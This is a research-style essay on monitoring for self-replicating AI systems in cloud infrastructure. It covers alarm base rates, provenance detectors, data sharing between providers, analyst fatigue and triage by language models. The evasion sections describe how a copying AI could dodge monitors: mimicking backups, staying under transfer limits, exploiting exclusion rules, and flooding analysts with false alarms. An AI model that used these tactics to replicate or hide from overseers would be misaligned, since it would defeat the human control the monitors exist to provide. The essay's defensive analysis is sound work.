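An AI system that keeps copying itself produces a sequence of events: a large transfer, a new machine, a model running on that machine, and then the same events again from there. Suppose for now that one company can see every machine involved. It handles 10,000 large transfers a day, and one transfer a year is part of a replication. The numbers in this example are invented.

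| Evidence so far | Harmless transfers that fit | Replications that fit |
|---|---|---|
| A large transfer | 10,000 a day | 100% |
| It goes to a machine rented within the past day | 200 a day | 80% |
| That machine starts running a model within an hour | 120 a day | 72% |
| It then sends a similar amount of data to another new machine | 1.2 a day | 36% |

At the third step, GPU load multiplies the odds by only 1.5, because people who copy a model to a new GPU usually intend to run it. The last step multiplies them by 50, on the assumption that companies normally send a model from central storage to each machine instead of passing it from one machine to the next. That assumption would fail on a cluster whose machines share model files with each other, as BitTorrent users do.

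Together the three later steps multiply the odds by 3,000. That is far above the threshold of 99 used for scanners, but the base rate is also far lower. Only about one alarm in 1,200 would be real if there were one real case a year, rising to 45% of alarms if there were 1,000. If customers' deployment records could also be used to rule out 98% of the remaining harmless transfers, about 4% of alarms would be real at one case a year. The improvement may be smaller in practice, because an engineer who copies models in an unusual way may also not record the deployment.

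A monitor that waits for the sequence to repeat may miss some replications and will detect others late. Air and colleagues ran a version of their experiment in which they saved each successful copy and used it to attack the next target. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19% of runs at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. Many replications may therefore stop before they repeat, although a failed attempt could still include a transfer. When the sequence does repeat, the second machine is already running a copy by the time it sends the weights on. A running score lets the monitor react earlier. After the first two pieces of evidence beyond the transfer itself, the odds are already 60 times higher, which might justify keeping more detailed records of that machine.

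### How well current detectors link events

Current research on attack chains mostly follows events within a single machine. The detectors it studies build a provenance graph, a map of which programs started other programs, opened files and contacted addresses, and look for unusual parts of it. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested five of these detectors in *How Far Should We Need to Go*, using data from customers of a large technology company's security services.

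One test used a real attack that had hijacked more than 2,000 cloud machines to mine cryptocurrency. The attackers guessed a weak database password, downloaded self-copying software through the Tor anonymity network and scheduled it to run regularly. This is probably the closest published test to replication. The best detector, Nodlink, flagged 86% of the malicious items in one machine's records for one day, but it also flagged 18.5% of the harmless ones, which came to about 39,800 false alarms. Magic flagged 51% of the harmless items and only 39% of the malicious ones. Orthrus raised only nine false alarms but found just nine of about 31,700 malicious items.

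Nodlink's result looks less discouraging when repeated alarms are grouped, because the same program may appear thousands of times. Its alarms concerned 433 distinct programs, files and addresses, and 112 of those belonged to the attack. In a separate test on a machine whose activity changed every day, Xiao and colleagues grouped similar processes and dismissed the most frequent ones. This lowered Nodlink's false-positive rate from about 25% to about 10%, and an analyst who checked one process per group would have had about a third as many processes to examine. But a filter that dismisses frequent behaviour might also dismiss a program that keeps copying itself.

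New machines are particularly difficult to monitor. When Xiao and colleagues trained the detectors on one machine and tested them on another, the average AUROC fell by 27%. A copy of an AI system may well run on a newly rented machine, which has no history from which a detector could learn what is normal.

Published precision can also be too high because it counts alarms that are near an attack but not on it. *Where the Numbers Come From* re-examined a detector called ThreaTrace, whose scoring rule counts malicious items within two links of an alarm as detected and ignores false alarms within two links of the attack. Its precision under this rule was 94%, but only 7 of its 994 alarms were on items labelled as part of the attack. In a replication chain, an item two links away could be a different customer's machine.

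A long chain is also hard for an analyst to interpret. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) proposes finding the smallest set of links whose removal from a flagged graph would stop the alarm from going off. These links are the reason for the alarm, so an analyst can start with them.

### Links that need another company's records

Not every link in a replication requires companies to share data.

| Link | Records needed | Who holds them |
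|---|---|---|
| Weights leave one machine for a newly rented one | Outgoing traffic; the date of the new rental | The providers at both ends |
| Weights arrive and a model starts running | Incoming traffic; GPU load | The receiving provider |
| Weights arrive and a similar amount of data later leaves | Incoming and outgoing traffic | The receiving provider |
| One customer controls accounts at two providers | Payment and sign-up details | Both providers |

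In Palisade's chain across three continents, HyperStack rented out the first machine, Spheron the second and third, and JarvisLabs the fourth. Spheron's records could therefore have shown two machines, one after the other, receiving a model, running it and sending it on. HyperStack would have seen only a large outgoing transfer, and JarvisLabs only a large incoming one. If a new machine downloads the model's weights from a public site, as Air and colleagues saw most often with Claude Opus 4.6, no direct transfer connects it to the previous machine.

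Privacy law restricts sharing but doesn't rule it out. The European Union's data protection law often treats internet addresses as personal data, though it accepts network security as a legitimate reason to process them if a company uses no more data than it needs. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share data about cyberattacks, provided they remove personal details unrelated to the threat. It is unclear whether this protection would cover sharing data about an AI system that paid for its machine and attacked nobody.

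The American protection may also lapse. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) gives its next expiry date as 11 December 2026. *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that 35 industry groups were pressing Congress in early November to extend it. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech. Companies could still share threat information without the law, but their lawyers would have more reason to refuse.

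Commercial secrecy may be the bigger obstacle. Traffic records can reveal who a provider's customers are and when one of them is preparing to release a product, and the provider receiving the records is usually a competitor. Hashing the addresses, or replacing each with a code computed from it, gives little protection by itself because the older and still common type of internet address has only about 4.3 billion possible values. A competitor could compute the code for every one and look up the match.

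Providers could ask each other narrow questions instead of exchanging records. If Spheron had seen one of its machines receive a model, run it and send it on, it could have asked JarvisLabs whether the destination was a new rental that had just started running a model. JarvisLabs could have answered yes or no without naming its customer.

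## How well a system that avoids detection can hide

Palisade's agents and Guan and colleagues' worm did not try to hide. A system trying to avoid an alarm would change its behaviour until a detector classified it as harmless, which security researchers call evasion. Nobody seems to have measured how well an AI system can hide its own copying, so the evidence comes from malware and human intruders, both of which have evaded detectors for decades.

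### Imitating normal behaviour

*Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) studies monitors that record the requests a program makes to the operating system. These monitors learn which short sequences of requests are normal for the program and raise an alarm at unfamiliar ones. In a mimicry attack, an intruder who has taken over the program does the damage using only sequences that the monitor accepts as normal.

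Wagner and Soto described the problem with two sets. *A* contains every sequence of actions that the monitor accepts without an alarm, and *M* contains every sequence that achieves the intruder's goal. An undetected attack exists exactly when the sets overlap:

$$A \cap M \neq \emptyset$$

*M* is usually large, because there are many ways to do the same damage. The monitor's designer can make *A* smaller in general, which produces more false alarms, or look for something that every sequence in *M* must contain and raise an alarm only at that.

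Wagner and Soto assumed that the intruder knew how the monitor worked and roughly what it had learned. They thought this was realistic because the code of a popular product tends to leak, and the same program behaves similarly on different machines. They tried to hide an existing attack on a file-transfer server from pH, a research monitor for Linux. Their first search found no undetectable version, because three of the attack's steps never occurred in the server's normal behaviour. They then dropped those steps, accepting a slightly different kind of damage, and within a few hours had a version that matched normal behaviour completely. They checked this version only against the monitor's records and didn't carry out the modified attack. The monitor restricted the intruder, but not enough to prevent serious damage.

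Goyal, Han and colleagues showed in *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* that mimicry can also work against newer monitors that use provenance graphs, which map the activity on a machine. *SoK: Timestamps Are Not a Time Model*, a 2026 review of intrusion detection on individual machines, describes a study in which mimicry evaded every graph-based detector tested without changing the attack's effect.

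Some recent detectors resist this better. *ProvAgent* (2026) describes one that learns what is normal for each program, so harmless-looking actions raise suspicion if they are unusual for that program. Its performance stayed stable under mimicry. The detector in *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) combines several views of the same graph, and adding 1,000 to 5,000 camouflage links reduced its accuracy only modestly. But both tests reused an attack that Goyal and colleagues had developed against older detectors. An intruder who studied the new detectors would probably evade them more successfully.

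A system that copies itself might use mimicry to make a transfer look like a backup, or a rental of computing power look like a start-up's. The 2026 review points out that mimicry can leave the records accurate, whereas an intruder who deletes or falsifies logs makes them unreliable. This difference favours infrastructure monitoring, because intruders usually can't reach its records. If a transfer passes as a backup in March, investigators with a better detector or a new lead could still find it in June, as long as the provider has kept the records.

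### Malware altered to fool classifiers

Many detectors are classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to tell malware from harmless software. An attacker can alter malware until a classifier labels it as harmless, but the altered version still has to work. The attacker can therefore add harmless features fairly freely, but removing suspicious ones may break the malware.

Malware can often evade detection through additions alone. In *Tarallo* (Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues, 2024), altered malware evaded two behavioural detectors up to 99% of the time and kept its original behaviour in 89% of cases. In *Learning to Look Benign* (2026), small additions to malware cut a detection rate from 87.5% to 44%.

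*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested attackers with less information. They trained an AI program to evade a substitute detector, then used it against seven Android malware detectors that returned only a verdict of harmless or malicious. It evaded them 78.8% of the time on average. The evasion strategy also transferred between detectors much better than the altered malware did, so an attacker could practise on one detector and be fairly well prepared for another.

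McFadden and colleagues also used the evasive samples to train more robust detectors. This cut the attacker's success rate to below 17%, even when the attacker had full access to the detector. The detectors gave less protection as the attacker gained kinds of modification that the defender hadn't trained against, so a defender would have to keep retraining them.

If a replication monitor stops a transfer the moment it crosses a threshold, the system can learn roughly where the threshold is. Sending the alarm only to the provider's staff avoids this, but the transfer then continues while they investigate.

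### From the laboratory to real computers

Detectors can also perform badly when nobody is trying to evade them. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why anomaly detection that worked in research papers was so rare in real networks. Their main explanation was that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its examples than at finding things it has never seen, which anomaly detection requires. Network traffic also varies greatly, mistakes do more harm than in, say, product recommendations, and operators can't tell from an alarm about unusual activity whether that activity is harmful. They advised designers to look for a narrow, well-understood kind of attack. Deliberate evasion worried them less, because it takes effort and most attackers at the time weren't interested in any particular victim.

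*ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap between how behavioural detectors perform in the laboratory and how they perform on customers' computers. Researchers normally train these detectors on records from a sandbox, a test machine where analysts run suspicious programs. In an antivirus product, the detector has to classify programs by what they do on a customer's computer. It also handles only the harder cases, because faster checks on the program's file have already dealt with the easy ones.

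Kaya and colleagues tested three published kinds of malware detector, each set to flag 1% of harmless programs. They used about a million records of programs running on customers' Windows computers in more than 100 countries, which an antivirus company had collected in 2018. The company's earlier checks could not classify these programs, but about 900 turned out to be malicious and 25,000 harmless. The researchers also used records from two commercial sandboxes, covering roughly 110,000 malicious and 40,000 harmless programs.

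| Training records | Test records | Detection rate | With the researchers' improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | About 95% | Not given |
| Sandbox | Customers' computers | About 17% | About 22% |
| Customers' computers | Customers' computers | About 49% | About 52% |

These results are for the best of the three detectors on customers' computers. The other two did worse there, although all three had exceeded 90% in the sandbox.

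Part of the drop came from the mix of malware. When Kaya and colleagues changed the sandbox test to contain the same malware families as the customers' computers, the detection rate fell from 93% to 63%. The harmless programs were also harder to classify. Updates to Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program, looked about two and a half times as suspicious as the average harmless program because they change sensitive parts of the system.

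Programs also behaved differently on different machines. The launcher for the game platform Roblox downloaded files or started a game, depending on what the user clicked, but in one sandbox it only wrote a log file and stopped. Malware varied even more, and a detector could flag it on one customer's computer and miss it on another's.

The detectors had also learned peculiarities of the sandboxes. Kaya and colleagues found more than 100 features that, in one sandbox, appeared only in malware records but did not indicate malware elsewhere. In one sandbox, for example, a file name associated with Spotify appeared in 3% of samples, all of them malware. On customers' computers, none of the programs with that file name were malware. Some malware also shuts down when it recognises a sandbox, so the detectors learned to treat very short records as suspicious, which misled them on real computers.

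More data from real computers would improve detection, but slowly. Training on a quarter, a half and all of the available records gave detection rates of 35%, 41% and 46%. If each further doubling added five percentage points, reaching 95% would take about a thousand times as much data. Kaya and colleagues don't expect more data to close the gap, because the difficult programs and the varying behaviour would remain.

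The data are old, cover only Windows and don't include network activity, so the exact percentages don't transfer to replication. The detectors also had each program's complete record, so a monitor that has to act before a copy is finished would probably do worse. A 1% false-positive rate would give the hypothetical provider 10,000 false alarms a day. A stricter setting would reduce the false alarms, but the detectors would have caught even less.

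The closest thing to sandbox records for replication is the data from experiments such as Palisade's. A detector trained on that data might learn how the researchers set up their machines, or that a break-in begins with one particular planted weakness. A high detection rate on staged copies is therefore fairly weak evidence that a monitor works. Buyers should ask instead for its false-positive rate on ordinary customers' transfers, excluding those easily matched to deployment records. Rules based on a transfer's size and destination may work better outside the laboratory because they don't depend on how the software was installed, but somebody would have to measure that too.

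### Detectors that go out of date

Classifiers get worse as software changes. *Moirae* (2026), *AsmRAG* (2026) and *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) each tested detectors on programs newer than their training data. The scores below are accuracy for CL-Malware and F1 for the others.

| Detector | Period | Score at the start | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| CL-Malware (Android) | 2017 to 2021 | 0.925 | 0.615 |
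| Classifier based on program files, tested by Saul and colleagues | About a year | 0.975 | 0.91 |
| Trident | About a year | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| EMBER | About 18 months | 0.948 | 0.905 |
| AsmRAG | About 18 months | 0.968 | 0.951 |

Trident probably kept its score because it also uses behaviour, which is harder for an attacker to alter than the contents of a file. Saul and colleagues had a language model study malware's behaviour and write about 14,000 detection rules. They kept 8,648 after discarding any that flagged even one of about 7,000 harmless programs or failed other checks. New malware often does some of the same things as old malware, so the old rules still caught it. But all the records came from sandboxes, so Trident could suffer the same losses that Kaya and colleagues found on real computers.

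A replication monitor would go out of date as models and harmless network activity change. Developers keep getting more ability out of smaller models, so a rule that ignores transfers below 50 gigabytes would miss increasingly capable systems. A company that starts moving models between offices every night may double the false alarms in a week, even if the detector stays the same. The operator should therefore reset the size threshold whenever a much smaller model becomes capable of replication, and measure the false-positive rate again each time.

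### Traces that cannot be removed

Whatever method an AI system uses to copy itself, the bytes of its weights must move, some machine must hold them in memory, and processors must draw power to run them. In Wagner and Soto's terms, every sequence in *M* contains all three of these, so a monitor that looks for them leaves fewer ways to evade it. An AI system can shrink these traces or spread them over time, but it then copies itself or runs more slowly.

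Suppose a monitor adds up everything a machine has sent to unfamiliar addresses in the past 30 days and raises an alarm at 10 gigabytes. A system that stayed just below this limit would need about 162 days to send a 54-gigabyte model. As with egress limits, the monitor also needs a total for the whole network, and it should keep one for each destination because the pieces of the model have to come together wherever it will run.

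Memory use is harder to reduce. Storing a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter instead of 16 shrinks it from 54 gigabytes to about 13.5, usually with some loss of quality. If the 16-bit version used all its parameters for every token, and had to read them from a disk at 5 gigabytes a second each time, one token would take about 11 seconds and a thousand would take three hours.

Power monitoring limits how much computing a hidden copy can do. A data-centre GPU can draw about 700 watts under full load. If an operator would notice an unexplained average of more than 70 watts, a copy could use the GPU at full load for only about a tenth of the time. The operator can measure power at the supply, where an intruder who controls the server can't alter the reading, and check whether the jobs scheduled on that server explain it. This check wouldn't expose a copy that ran inside an approved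 job, and one GPU's power use would be too small to notice in the total for a large data centre.

Backups and legitimate model servers leave the same traces as a self-copying AI system, so a monitor that looks for those traces may be hard to evade but still have very low precision.

Delay only helps if someone is likely to notice the copying in the meantime. With a constant daily chance *p*, as in the calculation by Brown and colleagues, the number of days defenders need for a 90% chance of noticing is

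$$T = \frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| Chance of noticing each day | Days for a 50% chance | Days for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 690 | About 2,300 |
| 2% | 34 | 114 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 |

A limit that stretches a transfer to 162 days is therefore enough at a 2% daily chance of detection, but not at 0.1%. An operator with a 0.1% chance would probably gain more from improving its other detectors than from tightening the limit. Regularly rebuilding servers from clean software can also interrupt a slow transfer, but the data already sent remains at the destination, so a system that regained access could resume the transfer.

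Slowing transfers is more useful against an outbreak than against a single theft. Suppose each copy makes another every hour, and defenders have a 1% chance a day of noticing any given copy. The system would reach 32 copies in five hours, with only about a 1% chance that defenders noticed one by then. If a limit of 10 gigabytes a day stretched each 54-gigabyte transfer to 5.4 days, reaching 32 copies would take 27 days, and the chance of noticing at least one would rise to about 81% because the copies would spend far longer on machines where somebody might find them.

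The developer of a closed frontier model may want most of all to keep even one complete copy from leaving its network. A long delay is still valuable, because the developer might release a successor or repair the weakness in the meantime, but the stolen model would work just as well after a hundred days. For models that anyone can download, a limit on outgoing data may cause no delay at all. The only physical traces left are then memory and power use on the new machine, which only its owner or provider can measure.

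### Deliberate false alarms

An attacker can also try to make a detector useless by triggering many false alarms. Suppose a provider's staff can check 100 alarms a day, and an attacker adds 900 false ones to the usual 100. If staff choose which alarms to check at random, a real one has a 10% chance of being checked that day. The attacker gains more if staff respond by raising the alarm threshold or switching off the detection rule, because the detector then misses real cases even after the false alarms stop.

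A sudden flood of alarms is suspicious, particularly if they come from a few accounts. Grouping them by account would turn 900 alarms into perhaps a dozen cases. A gradual increase is more dangerous because staff may come to accept each new level as normal. An operator that mutes a noisy rule should mute it only for the accounts that cause the noise, and should still check a random sample of the muted alarms.

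Detectors that measure physical traces also cost more to set off. To trigger an alarm on a 54-gigabyte transfer, an attacker has to send 54 gigabytes. At an assumed price of $0.09 per gigabyte, triggering 900 such alarms in a day would cost about $4,400. A rule that reacts to a suspicious command or file name costs almost nothing to trigger. This cost doesn't deter someone using a stolen account, or an AI agent that runs inside a developer's network and doesn't pay for transfers.

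Such an agent could have the same effect without intending to. If it regularly copied models to new machines as part of its work without recording the deployments, staff would learn to dismiss the alarms this triggered, and an alarm from an unauthorised copy would look like the rest. The developer can prevent this by barring agents from moving weights without a recorded deployment, even when the transfer is harmless.

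### How AI systems differ from malware authors

An AI system may know more about the monitor than most malware authors do. An agent that does engineering work for an AI company might be able to read the monitor's code and settings, and might have written some of them. On a stranger's network, it would know the published research but not what that network's monitor had learned. Keeping the settings away from agents is sensible, but Wagner and Soto would advise against relying on secrecy.

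Evasion also takes less human effort than it did when Sommer and Paxson downplayed it. Wagner and Soto needed a few hours of expert work to disguise one attack. The program in *REPLICANT* learned to evade detectors by trial and error, and a capable language model could probably also do part of the experts' work. Designers should therefore expect even ordinary, untargeted attacks to include attempts at evasion.

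An agent that evades detection in a test may not be able to stay hidden for long. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers AI agents inside four large AI companies, describes gaps in the companies' monitoring but concludes that the agents could not have hidden a sizeable rogue deployment from an active investigation. METR's more detailed *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) forecasts that such deployments will become substantially harder to stop within months.

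Self-copying AI systems differ from human intruders more in speed than in patience. Human intruders also wait, and a waiting copy still takes up disk space or memory, needs a machine that somebody pays for, and may lose access when a password changes. Palisade's agents made a copy in under an hour, but a system that has to stay below a volume limit gives up most of that speed. With well-chosen limits, a system that copies quickly is easier to detect, and one that copies slowly leaves defenders time to investigate.

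Making many copies helps an AI system survive but also makes it more likely to be detected. Suppose each copy has a 78.8% chance of avoiding an alarm, the average evasion rate against the Android detectors, and that the copies' chances are independent. With five copies, at least one almost certainly avoids detection, but there is also a 70% chance that at least one raises an alarm. Copies of the same model might all use the same disguise, which would make them more likely to succeed or fail together. A shared disguise also helps investigators, who can study one captured copy and search other machines for the same pattern.

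## Whether people can keep up with the alarms

The hypothetical cloud provider's monitor raises 100 false alarms a day. An analyst may close some in five minutes, but finding out whether a customer had permission to copy a model can mean searching deployment records and writing to the customer. At 20 minutes each, 100 alarms take about 33 hours of work a day. That requires more than four analysts working eight-hour shifts, or a team of about six if it also covers weekends. With one real case a year and a detection rate of 90%, each of the six would see a real case about once every seven years.

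If an analyst costs $60 an hour, the checking costs $730,000 a year, or about $800,000 for each real case that reaches an analyst. A large provider could afford that, but it's less clear that people can do this work well.

The team also needs spare capacity, because false alarms cluster. If it can check *c* alarms a day and *a* arrive on average, the time it needs to clear a burst of *B* extra alarms is

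$$\text{days to clear} = \frac{B}{c-a}$$

If 100 alarms arrive on a normal day, a team that can check 120 a day would need ten days to clear 200 extra alarms after the release of a popular open model, and a team that can check only 100 would never catch up. Palisade's agents made a copy in under an hour, so checking an alarm days later can help an investigation but can't stop the copying. Checking the newest alarms first keeps most waits short, but the oldest alarms may never get checked.

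### What analysts say about their alarms

Most large organisations have a security operations centre, a team that watches for alarms and investigates them. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who work in such centres and interviewed 21 people from seven centres. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The 99% in the title is an estimate by one lead analyst, who added that "we still have to look at them".

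The interviews showed that most of these alarms were benign triggers, not mistakes by the tool. For example, one tool kept correctly reporting outdated versions of Java at companies that had many of them. Other alarms were mistakes. One customer sold furniture called a drop table, and because "drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, every sale set off an alarm for a database attack.

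A better rule could fix the furniture alarm, but fixing a benign trigger requires knowing what the organisation has allowed, and analysts often don't know. At one centre, analysts saw a flood of unusual network traffic and asked the networking team, who sat next to them and couldn't explain it. The traffic came from a new security tool that nobody had told the analysts about. A cloud provider's analysts are much further from the customers whose model transfers they have to judge.

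Interviewees also said they lost respect for alarms that came without an explanation, and that analysts who work for outside customers forward too many alarms because they are afraid of missing something. Alahmadi and colleagues recruited a small sample through personal contacts, so the interviews are better evidence of what kinds of problems exist than of how common they are.

Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, measured how many alerts reached an American supercomputing centre with a nine-person security team. The centre's network monitor produced 115 million alerts between 2018 and 2022, or 24,000 to 134,000 a day. About 0.01% were associated with successful attacks, 49% were benign triggers and at least 27% were failed attacks. At 20 minutes per alert, checking even the lowest daily total would take 8,000 hours, so people can't have checked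 most alerts one by one. From 2020, software handled some alerts by blocking the addresses involved.

More staff wouldn't have solved the whole problem. Of the 11 successful attacks in those years, four were undetectable from the network alerts.

There is little good evidence on how many alarms organisations ignore. The Hacker News (2026) cites Intezer's figure of about 60%, but Intezer sells automated investigation and so benefits from a high number.

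### Whether people miss what they rarely see

Psychologists have found that people searching pictures miss rare targets more often than common ones, and call this the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

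The effect can be much larger for even rarer targets. Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a mobile game about airport security in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. At the hypothetical provider, one alarm in 40,000 is real, which is 60 times rarer than 0.15%.

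Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added test cases to the normal work of a breast-screening practice. With these included, about 1% of cases showed cancer. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a summary of the study, reports that radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in this setting, compared with 12% of the same cancers in a session where cancer was common.

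It's unclear how far this applies to security alarms. An analyst reads records instead of scanning a picture, can look up more information, and has minutes instead of seconds. Some of the laboratory misses also seem to come from haste. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that people respond faster when targets are rare, and miss far fewer if they can correct their last answer. A monitoring team could easily do the same by letting analysts reopen an alarm they have just closed.

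The closest test is Layman and Roden (2023), *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate on Analyst Performance*. Volunteers recruited at a university, many of them through computing courses, judged 50 alarms about logins from two distant cities. For one group, 50% of the alarms were false, and for the other, 86% were. The median participant in both groups caught about 85% of the real alarms. The average was lower in the group with more false alarms, 69% against 78%, but the difference was not statistically significant, and that group saw only seven real alarms.

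The second group took about 40% longer, and the median precision of its escalations (the alarms that participants passed on to a senior analyst) was 33% instead of 80%. Layman and Roden suggest that people who rarely see a real alarm learn less about what one looks like. But most of the fall in precision came from the higher share of false alarms the second group was given. The first group escalated roughly a fifth of its false alarms, and if the second had done the same, its precision would still have been only about 39%. Its judgement was therefore not much worse, at least over an hour. An earlier experiment with phishing emails, which Layman and Roden discuss, found that people missed more attacks, but only when 99% of the messages were harmless. Far fewer than 1% of the alarms the provider's analysts see would be real.

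Studies of working analysts give similar figures. *SIR-Bench* (2026) estimates that experienced analysts recognise 85% to 90% of real alarms and dismiss 70% to 80% of false ones. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), 12 employees of a security operations centre correctly judged 83% of the alarms they were shown from their own systems, but could rarely give a correct justification. The reason an analyst records for closing an alarm may therefore be of little use to a later reviewer.

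The chance that a provider recognises a replication is the monitor's detection rate multiplied by the share of real alarms that analysts recognise. If the monitor detects 90% of replications and analysts recognise 87% of real alarms, the provider recognises 78% of replications. If analysts recognise only 27%, as in the airport game, the provider recognises 24%. The overall rate is unknown when only one alarm in 40,000 is real, but it is probably below 78%.

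### Tuning and ranking

Analysts usually deal with a noisy rule by adding an exception to it. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) measured the effect in a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure, using 26 kinds of attack, including the theft of model weights. Exceptions cut the false alarms from one set of rules from 4,310 a day to 62, while the share of attacks detected fell only from 69% to 60%. That trade-off is excellent, but mainly for attacks the rule writers had in mind. The tuned rules caught 85% of the attack types that existed when they were tuned, and 22% of those that Canale added afterwards.

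Exceptions to detection rules also tend to stay in place. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) examined nine years of changes to Sigma, a widely used public collection of these rules. Maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and about 87% of exceptions were still in force after three years. Of the exceptions based on a file's location, 64% would also cover an attacker's program if the attacker gave it the right file name.

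A replication monitor could easily develop the same weakness. If analysts exclude every job called "nightly-backup", an AI system that can name its own jobs can use that name. Exceptions should therefore depend on the destination, as approvals do, and expire after perhaps 90 days, so somebody has to decide whether they are still needed.

Ranking lets analysts check the most suspicious alarms first. Suppose the provider's team can check only ten of its 100 daily alarms. If it picks them at random, it will catch 10% of real cases on average. If a score puts 80% of real cases in the top tenth, the team can catch that 80% by checking the ten highest-scoring alarms. Ranking works best after software has grouped related alarms.

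Roelofs and colleagues (2024) combined weak alerts in this way at a company with more than 50,000 employees and found all 592 attacks with two false positives. A replication monitor is unlikely to do as well, because its designers don't have hundreds of real cases to check the scores against. In Canale's simulation, analysts who opened the ten highest-ranked groups of alerts each day would have found 46% of attacks using the best ranking method and 25% using tuned rules alone.

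Ranking also gets harder as a company grows. When Canale multiplied the simulated company's staff and traffic by ten, the share of attacks that one method found within ten false alarms a day fell from 62% to 32%, because each attack was ranked against ten times as many harmless events. A large provider therefore has to rank events more accurately than a small one to catch the same share of attacks with the same number of analysts.

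### Planting test cases

If people miss real cases because they are rare, a manager could plant fake ones so that targets appear more often, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect, such as having two people search together or making people slow down. The only one that helped was a short period in which targets were common and people got feedback on each answer, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated screening task in which fake targets helped people find more real ones but almost tripled their false alarms, to about 20%, because people had become more willing to say yes without getting better at telling the cases apart.

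That trade may suit monitoring for replication better than cancer screening, where false alarms frighten patients. If planted cases made analysts escalate 20 of the provider's 100 daily false alarms instead of seven, a senior colleague would have 13 more to check each day, which is over four hours' work at 20 minutes each. The provider would have to decide whether a better chance of recognising the year's one real case is worth half a person's time. Planted cases should vary, because analysts may otherwise learn to recognise the fakes or watch only for the kind of copy the fakes imitate.

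### Triage by language models

A language model can check every alarm without getting bored. Analysts already use such models, though mainly as assistants. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes a study of 3,090 questions that 45 analysts put to GPT-4 over ten months. The analysts mostly asked for help understanding an alert and rarely asked the model to make an important decision. Even a model's summaries can be unreliable. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites research in which summaries that a model wrote alone often left out critical details or got facts wrong.

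Tests of models that decide for themselves have produced very different results.

| Test | Real attacks dismissed | False alarms closed | Model cost per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 100 alerts | 4% | 100% | Not given |
| GPT-4.1, five common methods, 1,247 alerts | 40% to 70% | At least 93% | Not given |
| GPT-4.1 with separate challenger and judge, same alerts | 3% | 99% | About $0.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, simulated company | 44% | 92% | About $0.001 |
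| Gemini 4, simulated company | 31% | 90% | About $0.01 |

The GPT-5 result comes from *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), which tested the model on 50 real alerts and 50 false ones. GPT-5 dismissed all the false ones. But a model that escalated 6% of false alarms would still have about a 5% chance of dismissing all 50, so the test can't show whether GPT-5 would send the provider's staff no false alarms a day or six a day.

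*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested models by giving them one alert at a time and letting them search the surrounding records. The models tended to treat an empty search as evidence that the alert was harmless. One common method dismissed 99% of real attacks when its searches found nothing, compared with 30% when at least one search returned a record. This failure is worrying for detecting replication, because a copy on a newly rented machine has almost no history to find. Asking the model to review its own answer made things worse, with one method correcting 16 mistakes but introducing 79.

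In their own design, AIDA, one agent gathers evidence and commits to a verdict, and another, which can't see the first one's reasoning, challenges it. A judge then decides or asks for more evidence, and it needs stronger evidence to close an alarm than to escalate it. AIDA missed seven of 225 attack alerts and escalated only about 12 of 1,022 harmless ones. At those rates, the hypothetical provider would pay about $11 a day for triage, and people would have roughly one false alarm a day to check.

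That estimate is far too optimistic, because the test was easier than it looks. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter designed with hindsight to escalate every alert from those two rules and close the rest would have beaten AIDA. Monitoring for replication is harder because it requires telling real alarms from harmless ones produced by the same rule. But GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models may well investigate better.

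Canale's simulation is a harder test because it includes harmless activity that resembles the attacks. The table counts an attack as lost if it had no alarms left after the model closed some. The model lost far fewer attacks under a fixed policy that sent the highest-risk alarms straight to people and let the model close others only if it was at least 90% confident. When the alarms were also ranked better, Gemini 4 cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day and lost none of the 127 attacks that the monitor had detected. It lost four attacks in three new simulations.

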